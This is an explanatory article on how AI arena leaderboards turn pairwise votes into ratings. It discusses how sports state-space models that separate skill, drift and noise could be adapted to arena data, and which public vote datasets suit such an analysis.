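# Separating skill, drift and noise in AI arena rankings with state-space rating models

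## How an arena turns votes into ratings, and why ratings move

An AI arena is a website where members of the public compare two answers to the same prompt without knowing which AI models wrote them. The operator uses their votes to compute a rating for each model and publishes the ranking as a leaderboard. The best-known arena is Arena, which the research organisation LMSYS opened as Chatbot Arena in 2023 and which later became a company called LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its leaderboard for text conversations listed 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes, according to Arena (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 more than the model in second place.

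A lead of 7 points may mean one model is better, but it may also come from luck, or from when the votes came in and who cast them. Statisticians who rate sports teams have a related problem, since a season's results reflect a team's ability, its changes in form and luck in each game. They often use state-space models to separate these. Whether the same method works on arena votes depends on how the votes arise and what the platform does with them.

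### From a prompt to the leaderboard

Suppose a visitor asks for help with a cover letter. The platform draws two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A, for B, for a tie or to reject both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that the platform asks for a comparison instead of a score because so many different people could hardly share one grading standard. Visitors also write their own prompts, so the tasks are not fixed in advance.

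Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), new and leading models can appear more often than others, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the table. The platform discards some votes, such as those on prompts that try to make a model reveal its name. Each remaining vote becomes a row of data with two model names and a verdict. A vote for one model over the other is called a *decisive vote*.

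### Strength and the Arena scale

The rating model behind the leaderboard is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each AI model one hidden number, its *strength*, written θ. Only differences in strength matter:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

If A and B have equal strengths, the probability that A beats B is one half. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the logarithm of the odds that A beats B is θ_A − θ_B. Differences in strength therefore add. If A is 0.3 above B and B is 0.2 above C, then A is 0.5 above C, even if A and C have never been compared directly.

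Published ratings use a different unit, which comes from the Elo system in chess. On the Arena scale 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's rating minus B's. A gap of 100 points gives the higher model 64% of decisive votes and a gap of 400 gives it 91%. At 8 points the figure is 51.2%, about one extra win in every 80 votes compared with an even match. One unit of θ equals 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 173.7 points. Anyone who refits the ratings should watch this conversion. Arena has described its scale as the coefficients times 400 plus 1,000, which is right only for coefficients in base-10 logarithms. Natural-log coefficients multiplied by 400 give gaps 2.3 times too wide.

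The meaning of the 64% for a 100-point gap depends on how a fit treats ties and style. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post on the rating method, counts each tie as half a win and half a loss, so the 64% is an expected score. If 30% of votes were ties, a model would need to win 70% of the decisive votes to reach it. Some fits also adjust for style, meaning the length and formatting of the answers. In such a fit, a 100-point gap means 64% of votes when the two answers do not differ in style, as *RSI Arena* (2026) specifies for its own ratings.

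The level of the scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every strength leaves every probability unchanged. An arena therefore sets the level with an *anchor*, a model or an average of models whose rating stays fixed, and a rating of 1,500 can be interpreted only if the anchor is known. Chatbot Arena at one time fixed the rating of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, at 1,114, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025). *RSI Arena* instead sets the average of its models to 1,000.

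### One constant strength for each model

The platform estimates every model's strength together from all the votes, using maximum likelihood: it finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. With these strengths, each model's predicted number of wins across all its votes equals the number it actually won. Because the strengths are estimated together, a vote between two models can change the rating of a third.

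Arena first used Elo ratings, which change after every game and give recent games more weight. LMSYS switched to a Bradley–Terry fit in December 2023 because it had the complete record of votes and most of the models were static, so their performance should not change. The order of the votes does not affect this fit, and the ratings became more stable as a result.

LMArena now computes ratings with Arena-Rank, an open-source package it released to replace the older LMSYS code. Arena-Rank fits the Bradley–Terry model, with optional terms for features such as style, and can reweight the votes. Because some pairs of models are matched more often than others, reweighting gives less weight to votes on the frequent match-ups. It does not adjust for when votes were cast. The fit uses a vote from last year and a vote from this morning on the same two models to estimate the same pair of constant ratings.

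If a model's true strength changes, its pooled rating changes slowly. If a hypothetical model stays at one level for 9,000 votes and its true strength then drops by 40 points, another 1,000 votes against similar opponents lower its pooled rating by only about 4 points. Arena acknowledges that a score fitted to all votes at once will not adapt when the distribution of votes changes, while one updated vote by vote adapts but never settles on a stable value.

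Chiang and colleagues define the score as the set of strengths that best predicts verdicts under a given distribution of match-ups and votes. If voters or prompts change from one month to the next, that distribution changes, and so does the quantity being estimated. Collecting more votes does not solve this, because it only gives a more precise average over the months in which the votes arrived.

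### Intervals, ranks and rank spreads

Each score has a margin, such as ±5, which marks a 95% confidence interval. Arena used to compute it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of votes at random from the recorded ones and refitting the model to see how much the scores vary. In July 2025 it switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Chiang and colleagues had already proposed "sandwich" standard errors, a kind of formula that remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry curve does not describe the win rates exactly. With either method, the interval reflects how much a score would vary between batches of votes drawn from the same mixture of people, prompts and dates, and does not account for changes in that mixture.

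The leaderboard turns these intervals into ranks. The *raw rank* is a model's position by score alone. The *rank spread* runs from the best to the worst position that the intervals allow. By Arena's definition, a model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit exceeds its lower limit. Three invented models show how this works:

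| Model | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 ± 6 | 1,494–1,506 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1,492 ± 5 | 1,487–1,497 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1,486 ± 4 | 1,482–1,490 | 3 | 2–3 |

B's interval overlaps both of the others, so B could rank anywhere from first to third. The intervals of A and C do not overlap, so A could be first or second, and C second or third. Arena treats two models as tied when their rank spreads overlap. Both A and C could be second, so Arena ties them even though their intervals are separate.

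Two models can also differ detectably even when their intervals overlap. If the errors of A and B are independent, the margin on their 8-point gap is the square root of 6² + 5², or about 7.8 points, so the interval for the gap just excludes zero. The rank spread is therefore a poor test of whether two particular models differ, though it works as a cautious summary of the whole table.

The width of a model's rank spread depends heavily on how many votes it has. Arena's text table has shown two models at 1,485 points. One had 43,925 votes, a margin of ±4 and a rank spread from 13th to 34th. The other had 3,995 votes, a margin of ±10 and a rank spread from 9th to 50th.

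### Skill, drift and noise

A ranking mixes three things. *Differences in skill* are differences in models' ability to win votes, given the voters and prompts of a stated period. Skill in this sense may or may not be what a buyer means by capability. *Drift* is lasting change in that ability. *Evaluation noise* is chance variation that would come out differently if the same models met again in the same period.

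Drift has two forms. *Model drift* is a change in how a served AI system behaves under an unchanged name. *Evaluation drift* is a change in ratings or verdicts caused by the voters, prompts, interface or vote processing while the models stay the same. A provider may need to repair a model after model drift, but not after evaluation drift.

A hypothetical model, M, has a rating of 1,490 in March and 1,480 in April, each fitted to that month's votes alone. The fall may be noise. With about 7,000 votes a month against evenly matched rivals, each rating has a margin of error of roughly 8 points and the difference between them has a margin of about 11, so a 10-point fall would be unremarkable even if nothing had changed.

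Model M's rating can also fall because the competition has become stronger. Suppose the scale fixes the average rating of all listed models, 40 models were listed in March, and ten more join in April, each 50 points above the old average. The average would rise by 10 points, so the fit lowers every older model's rating by 10, including M's, to keep the average fixed. M answers exactly as before, but its lower rating correctly reflects its standing in a stronger field.

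Model drift would produce the same figures if M's provider had substituted a cheaper system under the same name. LMSYS warned in 2023 that hosted proprietary models may change without notice, and it requests specific versions where it can.

The prompts may have changed instead. Say M wins 60% of votes on general questions and 46% on programming, and programming grows from 20% to 30% of prompts. M's overall share drops from 57.2% to 55.8%, which lowers its rating by 10 points on the Arena scale. When Arena began counting votes from a new source in May 2026, it noted that the added prompts were longer, harder and more often about coding, and that scores might shift slightly.

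Voters can change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of *frozen models*, those with fixed weights or a dated version that the provider says does not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. This suggests that the change in voting did not distort ratings built on decisive votes, at least for those pairs and that year, but it can distort ratings from a fit that counts "both are bad" as a tie. If the stronger model keeps 64% of decisive votes while decisive votes fall from 70% to 62% of the total, its fitted lead falls from 69 points to 61, even though neither the models nor voters' preference between them has changed.

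An early case on Arena shows how hard it is to tell the causes apart. LMSYS had combined the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March and June 2023, under one name. When it separated them, the March version rated 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap at which the March version would be expected to win 57% of votes between the two. But the June version had replaced the March version on the platform, so the two had faced different voters and partly different opponents. LMSYS listed three possible explanations: the users had changed, the older version had never met the newer competitors, or people really did prefer it. It then put the March version back online to compare both over the same period. After 1,000 new votes, the older version was still doing well. By a rough calculation, that many votes leave a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so luck is unlikely to explain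 the whole gap, but its size is still uncertain.

Putting an old model back online is not always possible, and a leaderboard with hundreds of models needs a more systematic method. A *state-space model* describes a hidden state that changes over time and noisy observations of that state. For an arena, the state is the set of AI models' strengths in each week or month, and the observations are the votes. One part of the state-space model describes how far a strength tends to move between periods, and another, such as the Bradley–Terry formula, describes how votes depend on strengths. Fitting both parts together estimates how much of a rating's movement is more than chance in the votes would explain. The fit alone cannot show whether the AI model or the judging changed. Analysts need further evidence for that, above all from frozen models.

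The leaderboard's published intervals show approximately which parts of its ranking would stay the same if people voted again in the same month, but the leaderboard gives no figure for which parts would stay the same if they voted in another month.

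## How sports models separate talent, drift and game noise

Anyone who rates chess players has to decide how much weight to give old games. Counting only recent games throws information away, but pooling all of them gives a result from years ago as much weight as one from last week. The Arena leaderboard pools its votes this way. *Paired Comparison Models with Time-Varying Parameters* (Glickman, 1993) gives old games less weight and estimates how much less from the games themselves. In 1998 Glickman and Hal Stern published *A State-Space Model for National Football League Scores*, which later sports models extend.

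### Glickman and Stern's football model

Glickman and Stern model the margin of victory in American football:

y = θ_home − θ_away + α_home + error

Here y is the home team's winning margin in points, which is negative if it lost. The two θ terms are the teams' strengths that week, also in points. The term α_home is the home team's advantage from playing in its own stadium. *Improving paired comparison models for NFL point spreads by data transformation* (Matthews, 2005) puts this advantage at about three points in the National Football League (NFL). Suppose the home team is 4 points above average and the visitors are 2 points below average. The expected margin is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 points. If the home team wins by 3, the error for that game is −6.

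Glickman calls this kind of formula the observation equation, because it links the hidden strengths to something people can see. A system equation describes how the strengths move:

θ next week = γ × θ this week + random change

The carry-over γ is the fraction of a team's distance from the league average that remains, on average, a week later. With γ = 0.9, a team 10 points above average should be about 9 points above average the next week. With γ = 1, teams have no tendency to return to the average, and strength follows a random walk. Matthews chose this version for simplicity when he modelled the 2003 and 2004 seasons. The random change in strength averages zero, and its variance is the *innovation variance*. Glickman and Stern use one system equation between weeks within a season and another between seasons.

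Statisticians can tell drift from noise in such a model because luck in one week does not carry over to the next, while a change in strength does. Suppose a team's weekly results measure its strength with a standard error of 50 Arena points, and its strength follows a random walk with a standard deviation of 20 points per weekly step. The difference between two measurements a week apart then has a variance of 50² + 50² + 20² = 5,400, or a standard deviation of 73 points. Over 25 weeks, the drift adds 25 steps of variance instead of one, which raises the total to 15,000 and the standard deviation to 122. Without drift, the standard deviation would be 71 over either interval. The part of the variance that grows with time therefore gives the size of the drift, and the constant part gives the noise.

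These two variances determine how much weight a new result gets. Suppose the current estimate puts the same team 60 points above average, with a standard error of 15. Because the team's strength may change over the next week, the standard error rises to √(15² + 20²) = 25 before the next game. That game's result points to a strength of 110. The result has a variance of 2,500, against 625 for the estimate, so it gets a weight of 625 / 3,125, or 20%, and the estimate rises to 70. With an innovation variance of zero, the new result would get a weight of only 8% and the estimate would rise to 64. The data therefore determine Glickman's compromise between old and new games, and the model discounts old results faster the more strengths drift.

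State-space models also use results from other seasons to estimate a team's current strength. The New England Patriots won all 16 of their regular-season games in 2007. A Bradley–Terry model fitted only to that season's wins and losses would give them an infinite strength, because a higher strength always makes an unbroken record more probable. A state-space model usually avoids this because it assumes that a team's strength tends to change by limited amounts, so results from other seasons keep the estimate finite. Koopmeiners, in *A Comparison of the Autocorrelation and Variance of NFL Team Strengths*, found that state-space models fit NFL data better than Bradley–Terry models fitted to each season separately.

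### Why win–loss records mislead

Margins of victory are useful for comparing teams within one sport, but not across sports. NFL and basketball games end about ten points apart on average, while hockey and baseball games end only a few goals or runs apart. About a quarter of hockey games go to overtime or a shootout. *How Often Does the Best Team Win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) compares the NFL with three other North American leagues: the National Basketball Association (NBA), the National Hockey League (NHL) and Major League Baseball (MLB). Wins and losses are the only result all four share, but they are a poor basis for comparison.

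The main problem with comparing records across leagues is that their seasons differ in length. In the period studied, an NFL team played 16 regular-season games a year, an NBA or NHL team 82 and an MLB team 162. The best record in a year is typically about 87% wins in the NFL and 61% in MLB, which makes football look far more unequal. But if all teams were equally good and every game were a coin toss, the luckiest of 32 football teams would still win about 12 of its 16 games, or 75%, while the luckiest of 30 baseball teams would win about 94 of 162, or 58%. Much of the gap between 87% and 61% would therefore exist without any difference in talent.

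Economists have tried to correct for this with the Noll–Scully ratio, which divides the actual spread of win totals by the spread that luck alone would produce among equal teams. The correction fails because luck averages out over a long season, while differences in talent persist. If teams' true chances of winning had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, the ratio would be about 1.1 after a 16-game football season and 2.0 after a 162-game baseball season, so baseball would look much less balanced even though the spread of talent was the same.

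A team's record also depends on which opponents it played. Teams in all four leagues play some opponents more often than others, and the NFL gives teams that finished high in their division some harder opponents the next year.

### Betting odds in place of results

To fit one model to every league, Lopez and colleagues replaced results with betting odds. In one example, bookmakers priced the Chicago Cubs at −127 and the Arizona Diamondbacks at +117. At −127, a bettor stakes $127 to win $100 and breaks even if the Cubs win 127/227, or 55.9%, of the time. At +117, a $100 stake wins $117, so a bet on the Diamondbacks breaks even if they win 100/217, or 46.1%, of the time. These percentages add up to 102% because the bookmaker keeps a margin. Dividing each by the total gives win probabilities of 54.8% for the Cubs and 45.2% for the Diamondbacks.

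A probability of 54.8% from the betting odds carries more information than knowing only that the Cubs won. The odds also reflect what bettors know about injuries, line-ups and weak teams that are losing on purpose, as Lopez points out in *a state space model to evaluate sports teams*, a blog post with code. The data cover eleven seasons from 2006 to 2016 (ten for the NFL) and include odds for more than 99% of the games in each league.

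The method depends on accurate odds. Lopez and colleagues sorted each league's games into ten groups by implied probability, compared expected home wins with actual ones and found no significant mismatch. On average, though, the odds slightly overestimated home teams' chances in all four leagues. NBA home teams won 59.5% of games while the odds implied 61.5%, a gap that chance would rarely produce over 13,000 games. This bias should mostly inflate the estimated home advantage and have little effect on estimated team strengths, because every team plays about half its games at home.

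An error in the drift is harder to rule out. *Learning and Efficiency in a Gambling Market*, a study of NFL games and betting lines, found no strong evidence that the market was inefficient, but bettors appeared to give recent games too little weight. If so, strengths inferred from odds lag a little behind real changes in the teams.

### The four-league model

For a game between two teams in a given week, Lopez and colleagues use this observation equation:

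logit(p) = θ_home − θ_away + α₀ + α_home + ε

Two system equations, one for weeks and one for seasons, have the same form as in Glickman and Stern's model:

θ next week = γ_week × θ this week + random change

θ at the start of next season = γ_season × θ at the end of this season + random change

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Probability that the home team wins, taken from the odds; logit(p) is the same quantity in log-odds |
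| θ | A team's strength in one week, in log-odds |
| α₀ | Home advantage shared by the whole league |
| α_home | What a particular team's home city adds to that advantage or takes away from it |
| ε | What is left over in one game's odds, with standard deviation σ_game |
| γ_week, γ_season | Carry-over from one week, or one season, to the next |
| σ_week, σ_season | Standard deviation of the random change between weeks, or between seasons |

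Without the home terms and ε, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. As in an arena, only differences in strength affect the probabilities, so Lopez and colleagues fix the level by making the strengths in each league sum to zero every week. A team with a strength of zero is therefore always average, and a team with a strength of 1.0 has a 73% chance of beating an average team at a neutral venue. However, if every team in a league improved by the same amount, their strengths in the model would not change. The city effects also sum to zero, so α₀ represents a typical home advantage.

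Lopez and colleagues use Bayesian methods to fit the model separately to each league. They start from broad assumptions about the unknown quantities, then draw thousands of sets of strengths and variances that are plausible given the odds. They average these draws to get estimates and use the spread of the draws to measure how uncertain the estimates are.

### Estimates for the four leagues

The figures below are in log-odds, except for the carry-overs, which have no unit. Numbers in brackets are converted to Arena points, at 173.7 points per unit of log-odds. The spread is the standard deviation of the estimated strengths over all teams, weeks and seasons.

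| League | Games | Spread of strength | Weekly innovation, σ_week | Weekly carry-over | Seasonal carry-over | Game-level deviation, σ_game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 13,290 | 0.660 (115) | 0.166 (29) | 0.977 | 0.618 | 0.274 |
| NFL | 2,560 | 0.559 (97) | 0.147 (26) | 0.978 | 0.690 | 0.233 |
| NHL | 13,020 | 0.246 (43) | 0.053 (9) | 0.993 | 0.542 | 0.105 |
| MLB | 26,728 | 0.182 (32) | 0.027 (5) | 1.002 | 0.618 | 0.201 |

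An NBA team one standard deviation above the average would beat an average team at a neutral venue 66% of the time, compared with 55% for an MLB team. At the extremes, the Patriots peaked at 1.91 on the log-odds scale during their unbeaten season, about 330 Arena points above the average, and the NBA's Miami Heat fell to −2.2 in 2007–08, about 380 points below it.

Team strength also drifts about six times as much in the NBA as in MLB in absolute terms. Much of this difference arises because NBA team strengths are more spread out. A typical weekly change is 25% of the league's spread in the NBA and 15% in MLB. Lopez and colleagues suggest that injuries, trades and rested players matter more in basketball because so few players are on the court at once.

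Small weekly changes in strength add up over a season. Because the variances of the random steps add, the typical total change grows with the square root of the number of steps. A baseball team whose strength takes random steps of 4.7 points a week typically moves about 24 points over the 27 steps of a season, which is large compared with the league's spread of 32. A leaderboard built on constant strengths would leave out this change, even though a 4.7-point step would hardly show in any one week.

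The carry-over pulls team strengths back toward average. By these estimates, an NBA team that starts the season 100 points above average should be about 57 points above it after 25 weeks and about 35 points above it at the start of the next season. In baseball, the pull within a season is too weak to detect, and a random walk describes MLB team strengths about as well as a model that includes the pull.

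For comparison, Glickman and Stern estimated football's carry-over at 0.99 from week to week and 0.82 from season to season. Their 95% interval for the seasonal figure ran from 0.52 to 1.28, so their five seasons of scores could not show whether teams fall back towards the average at all. The interval of Lopez and colleagues runs from 0.61 to 0.77. They used twice as many seasons, and odds instead of scores, and do not know which of these narrowed the interval. Both studies found a trade-off between the weekly and seasonal carry-overs. If the model pulls teams towards the average more within seasons, it needs to pull them less between seasons, so the data determine the total pull better than its timing.

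Home advantage also differs between the leagues. A home team should beat an equal opponent 62% of the time in the NBA, 58.9% in the NFL, 55.5% in the NHL and 54% in MLB. The NBA figure corresponds to 85 Arena points, or most of a standard deviation in team strength. A model without a home term would treat home advantage as noise, or as strength for any team that has played more home games than away games.

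### How often the better team wins

Lopez and colleagues use simulation to estimate how often the better team wins. They pick a season, a week and two teams at random, draw plausible strengths for both, add game-level variation and compute the better team's probability of winning. They do this 1,000 times for each league, with and without home advantage.

At a neutral venue, the better team's median probability of winning is 67% in the NBA, 64% in the NFL, 57% in the NHL and 56% in MLB. The better team has more than a 75% chance in about 27% of NBA pairings, but in almost no NHL or MLB pairings. When the better team plays at home, its chance of winning is between 68% and 84% in the middle half of NBA games and between 57% and 63% in the middle half of MLB games. These probabilities are based on team strengths at a single point in time, so season length does not distort the comparison.

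The simulations also show that MLB would need a 16-team tournament with series of about 75 games in every round for its playoffs to reward the best teams as reliably as the NBA's do.

A team can be almost certainly better than its opponent and still lose to it often. Lopez fitted a simpler version of the model to the 2017–18 NHL season and found a 99.4% probability that the Pittsburgh Penguins were stronger than the Philadelphia Flyers. Yet in 10,000 simulated playoff series of up to seven games, the Penguins beat the Flyers only 66% of the time. More data could raise the 99.4% but would hardly affect the 66%, which depends on how far apart the teams are. Likewise, millions of arena votes can establish with near certainty that one AI model leads another by 8 points, but the leader will still win only 51.2% of decisive votes.

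### What the game-level variance measures

The game-level deviation σ_game does not measure the luck of a single game. If it did, hockey, which has the lowest value of the four leagues, would be the most predictable, and basketball, which has the highest, would be the least. The simulated win rates put the leagues in nearly the reverse order.

Each observation is a probability that the market set before the game began, so no lucky bounce or bad call in that game can affect it. σ_game measures how far the odds for one game depart from what the two teams' strengths and home advantage predict. In baseball, this is probably because the starting pitcher changes from game to game and pitchers vary in quality. MLB's σ_game is almost twice the NHL's, although baseball teams are closer in strength than hockey teams.

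A test of the model's predictions supports this reading. Lopez and colleagues refitted the model each week, using only odds up to that point, and scored its predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen home win had been given a higher home-win probability than a randomly chosen home loss. In the NBA, the model and the betting market both scored 0.756. In MLB, the market scored 0.605 and the model 0.573, as one would expect if the odds reflected who was pitching and the model's predictions did not.

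If two equal hockey teams play at a neutral venue, a σ_game of 0.105 means that the odds for 95% of such games would imply a win probability between about 45% and 55% for either team. At any of these odds, the result is still close to a coin toss. This randomness is the largest source of luck in the sport, but the observation equation has no term for it because it describes odds rather than results.

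Arenas have no betting market, so no published probability that answer A will beat answer B is available before a visitor votes, and the platform records only the outcome. One result between equal opponents gives as much information about their difference in strength as a measurement with a standard error of 2 log-odds, or about 350 Arena points. One NHL betting price has a deviation of 0.105 log-odds, or 18 points, so by this rough calculation it takes some 360 results to match a single price. A model of arena votes therefore needs an observation equation for wins and losses, as in Glickman's treatment of chess, and the σ_game values from sport cannot be used as estimates of the noise in votes.

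### What the model takes for granted

Lopez and colleagues say their method requires only paired events, outcome probabilities and a unit of time. But the model also relies on several other features of sports leagues.

The set of teams was stable in all four leagues. Each league had 30 or 32 teams throughout the period, and the only disruption was that two teams moved to another city. The league average, which defines zero on the rating scale, therefore meant nearly the same thing from week to week, whereas new AI models join an arena all the time. The teams must also be connected through their opponents. Glickman notes that if a league splits into two groups that never play each other, the results can rank the teams within each group but cannot compare the groups.

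The model also assumes that teams change gradually. It draws their random changes from a normal distribution with the same variance for every team in a league, so very large jumps are rare. Lopez justifies this by observing that teams generally evolve slowly. The model can still follow a steady climb, as it did when the Vegas Golden Knights rose from near the bottom of the NHL to near the top within the 2017–18 season. The model handles abrupt changes less well. Lopez and colleagues admit that it cannot gauge a basketball team accurately on a night when the team rests its stars, and they suggest letting the variance change over time as one alternative. AI systems can also change abruptly, because a provider can replace an entire system overnight.

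League rules help pull teams towards the average. The weakest teams generally get the first choice of new players, so they tend to improve. Between seasons, the average NHL team moves 46% of the way to the league average. An autoregression with γ below 1 suits this system, but AI models have no draft to help the weak ones catch up.

League offices set the schedule before the season starts, whereas an arena's operator picks the pairs while voting is under way. A team cannot choose easy opponents or add games while it is in form, so the schedule carries little information about how strength is changing during the season. The NFL's habit of matching teams by last year's rank distorts win–loss records, but the model corrects for this by accounting for each opponent's strength. Deliberate losing is harder to handle. Some NBA teams field weak sides late in the season to improve their draft position,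 and Lopez and colleagues think this may be why the worst NBA teams are rated further from zero than the best.

Finally, the rule for winning has to stay the same. The team with the higher score wins in every stadium and every season, whereas each arena voter applies their own standard. A possible exception in sport is the NHL, which changed how it awards points in the standings in 2005–06. The change unintentionally encouraged teams to take more games to overtime, where the outcome is roughly a coin toss. Hockey teams reached a strength of 0.55 or more in a season seven times in the data, all in 2008–09 or earlier. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the teams may have become more equal, or that the points change may have altered how betting markets judge them. Either would shrink the estimated strengths, so the estimates alone cannot show which one happened.

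## Choosing the votes and recording how they were produced

A state-space model of arena ratings needs dated individual votes. It also needs a record of how the platform collected and filtered them, because a new filter can move ratings even when the models stay the same. Unlike sports leagues, which publish every result and seldom change their rules, Arena has released only some of its votes and has changed its interface and filters many times. It also lets AI companies test several models privately before deciding which one to release.

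### Which votes are public

The largest public dataset is a log of 1,799,991 votes on 129 models, which LMSYS released in August 2024 so that others could reproduce its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues took their frozen pairs from this log. Each row lists the two models, the verdict, the time of the vote and an identifier for the voter. It also lists the prompt's language, the lengths of the prompt and both answers, and tags for features such as code or difficulty. The log does not include the text of the prompts or answers.

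Two smaller releases do include the texts. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used both alongside the log. The "100k" release overlaps the log's last months, while the "140k" release covers 53 newer models. Arena has also published the history of its leaderboards, which contains scores but no votes.

| Dataset | Votes | Period | Dates | Can an analyst follow a voter? | Texts |
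|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1,799,991 | 24 April 2023 to 14 August 2024 | Yes | Yes, through a code | No |
| 100k release | 106,134 | June to August 2024 | Yes | Better to use the log | Yes |
| 140k release | 135,634 | 17 April to 25 July 2025 | Yes | Only within one session | Yes |
| Leaderboard history | None | From May 2023 | Publication dates only | No | No |

LMSYS derived the voter code from the network address, so it identifies a device or network, not a person. One person may have several codes, and people in an office may share one. The log has 491,867 codes, and most appear only briefly. Of the codes used to judge frozen pairs, the 6% that were active for a month or more account for 29% of the votes, and the most active 1% account for 22%. An analyst should therefore refit the model without the most active codes to see whether a few voters drive the results.

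The fields that LMArena lists for the 140k release include a session identifier but no voter code. The identifier groups the votes from one continuous conversation, and LMArena assumes that one person usually cast them all.

Other releases can fill gaps. LMSYS (2023) published 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023, with texts and anonymised user identifiers. These help cover the early months, where the log is sparse. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses data from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The arena's July 2026 release holds about 208,000 reactions to at least 119 models. Users chose both models themselves in 19% of the decisive French votes, and another 8% came from a mode that pairs a large model with a small one. An analyst should separate these from the 72% with random pairs.

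The log is the best choice for a first state-space model because it is large, spans almost 16 months and identifies voters. The 140k release can then show whether the results hold for newer models, though its 14 weeks are too short to reveal much about slow drift. Neither dataset covers the models now at the top of the leaderboard, and the log contains only about a fifth as many votes as the 9.2 million behind Arena's text ratings in November 2026. Together, the Arena releases contain no votes from September 2024 to mid-April 2025 or after 25 July 2025.

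### Why published scores cannot replace votes

The leaderboard history is a poor substitute for the votes themselves. Arena has released every leaderboard it published across ten arenas, with the category and publication date of each entry. An analyst could fit a state-space model to these scores, treating each as a noisy measurement of an AI model's strength on that date, but this would assume that the noise is independent from one measurement to the next. Successive leaderboards use largely the same votes, so their noise is not independent.

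Suppose a model has 9,000 votes at one publication and 10,000 at the next. The two scores share 9,000 votes, so any luck in those votes affects both. If the model and its opponents are evenly matched, the scores have standard errors of about 3.7 and 3.5 points. Their difference would have a standard deviation of about 5 points if the scores were independent, but it is only 1.2 because they share so many votes. A state-space model that treated the scores as independent would estimate far less noise than their margins imply, and could count luck in the early votes as lasting strength.

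This series also distorts real changes, because pooled scores respond slowly. A sudden 40-point drop after 9,000 votes lowers the pooled score by only 7 points after 2,000 more votes and by 20 after 9,000 more, so it looks like a long, gradual decline.

An analyst can estimate the rating for the newest 1,000 votes alone as roughly ten times the new score minus nine times the old one. But if the published scores are rounded to whole points, rounding alone can put this estimate off by up to 9.5 points. Even unrounded scores would give only an approximation, because Arena also reweights votes and applies some new filters to old votes.

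The history still shows when a model entered the leaderboard and provides an independent check on a refit from the log. If every score moves on the same day, a change in method is a more likely cause than a change in all the models.

### Names and the systems behind them

The next step is to classify every model name. A *moving alias* is a name behind which the provider may change the system, such as "gemini-pro". Chen and colleagues sorted the 129 names in the log into three classes:

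| Class | Names | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dated versions that the vendor describes as fixed | 33 | gpt-4-0613, claude-3-opus-20240229 |
| Open models with one published set of weights | 73 | llama-2-70b-chat, mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1 |
| Moving aliases | 23 | claude-1, gemini-pro, chatgpt-4o-latest |

They also counted consumer products and models that search the web as moving aliases, since these can change without a new name. The 18 dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic form a stricter group, because both companies offered them as pinned versions alongside undated names that moved to newer models. Some other dated names belong to previews and experimental releases. An analyst should mark these doubtful cases and repeat the fit without them.

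A model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour, because a provider can change the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message) or the limit on answer length. To look for such changes, Chen and colleagues tracked each frozen model's answer length, holding the opponent and prompt length constant. Only eight of the 40 models they checked passed their test for stable length. Answers from gpt-4-0613 hardly changed in length, while those from llama-3-70b-instruct grew by 5.9% a month. The Llama model's weights could not have changed, so either the prompts or how it was served must have. In April 2026 Arena's policy still allowed a provider to choose a system prompt for a public model, though the current version no longer mentions this.

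The platform can also change what a name refers to. In March 2026 Arena gave an older version of the image model grok-imagine-image a dated name, and the plain name now refers to the latest version. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in four arenas, using only votes from 1 July onwards. In August it replaced the scores of two image models hosted by another company with scores from the developer's own service. The analyst therefore needs a table showing which system each name referred to and between which dates. If a name moved to a new system on a known date, the rating model should treat the two systems as separate competitors.

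### Choosing a time step

A shorter time step shows changes sooner but leaves fewer votes in each period. A rating based on 1,000 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 11 points, compared with about 22 points for 250 votes. Weekly ratings are therefore useful only for models that get enough votes each week.

The log has about 13,000 votes a month on frozen pairs from May to December 2023 and about 156,000 a month in 2024, so monthly steps are reasonable for 2023 and weekly steps for 2024. The random walk from sports models can handle both if a four-week step gets four times the weekly innovation variance.

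It also helps to start a new period on the date of any known platform change, so that no period mixes votes from before and after. On 7 August 2024, in the last week of the log, traffic rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 votes a day, and the share of "both are bad" verdicts jumped at the same time. An analyst should fit the model with and without that week, because no later data can confirm or correct a jump in the final period.

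### Repeated prompts and follow-up votes

Many visitors send the same prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena sent to models from the AI company Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates would have cut the monthly totals by 20% on average and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

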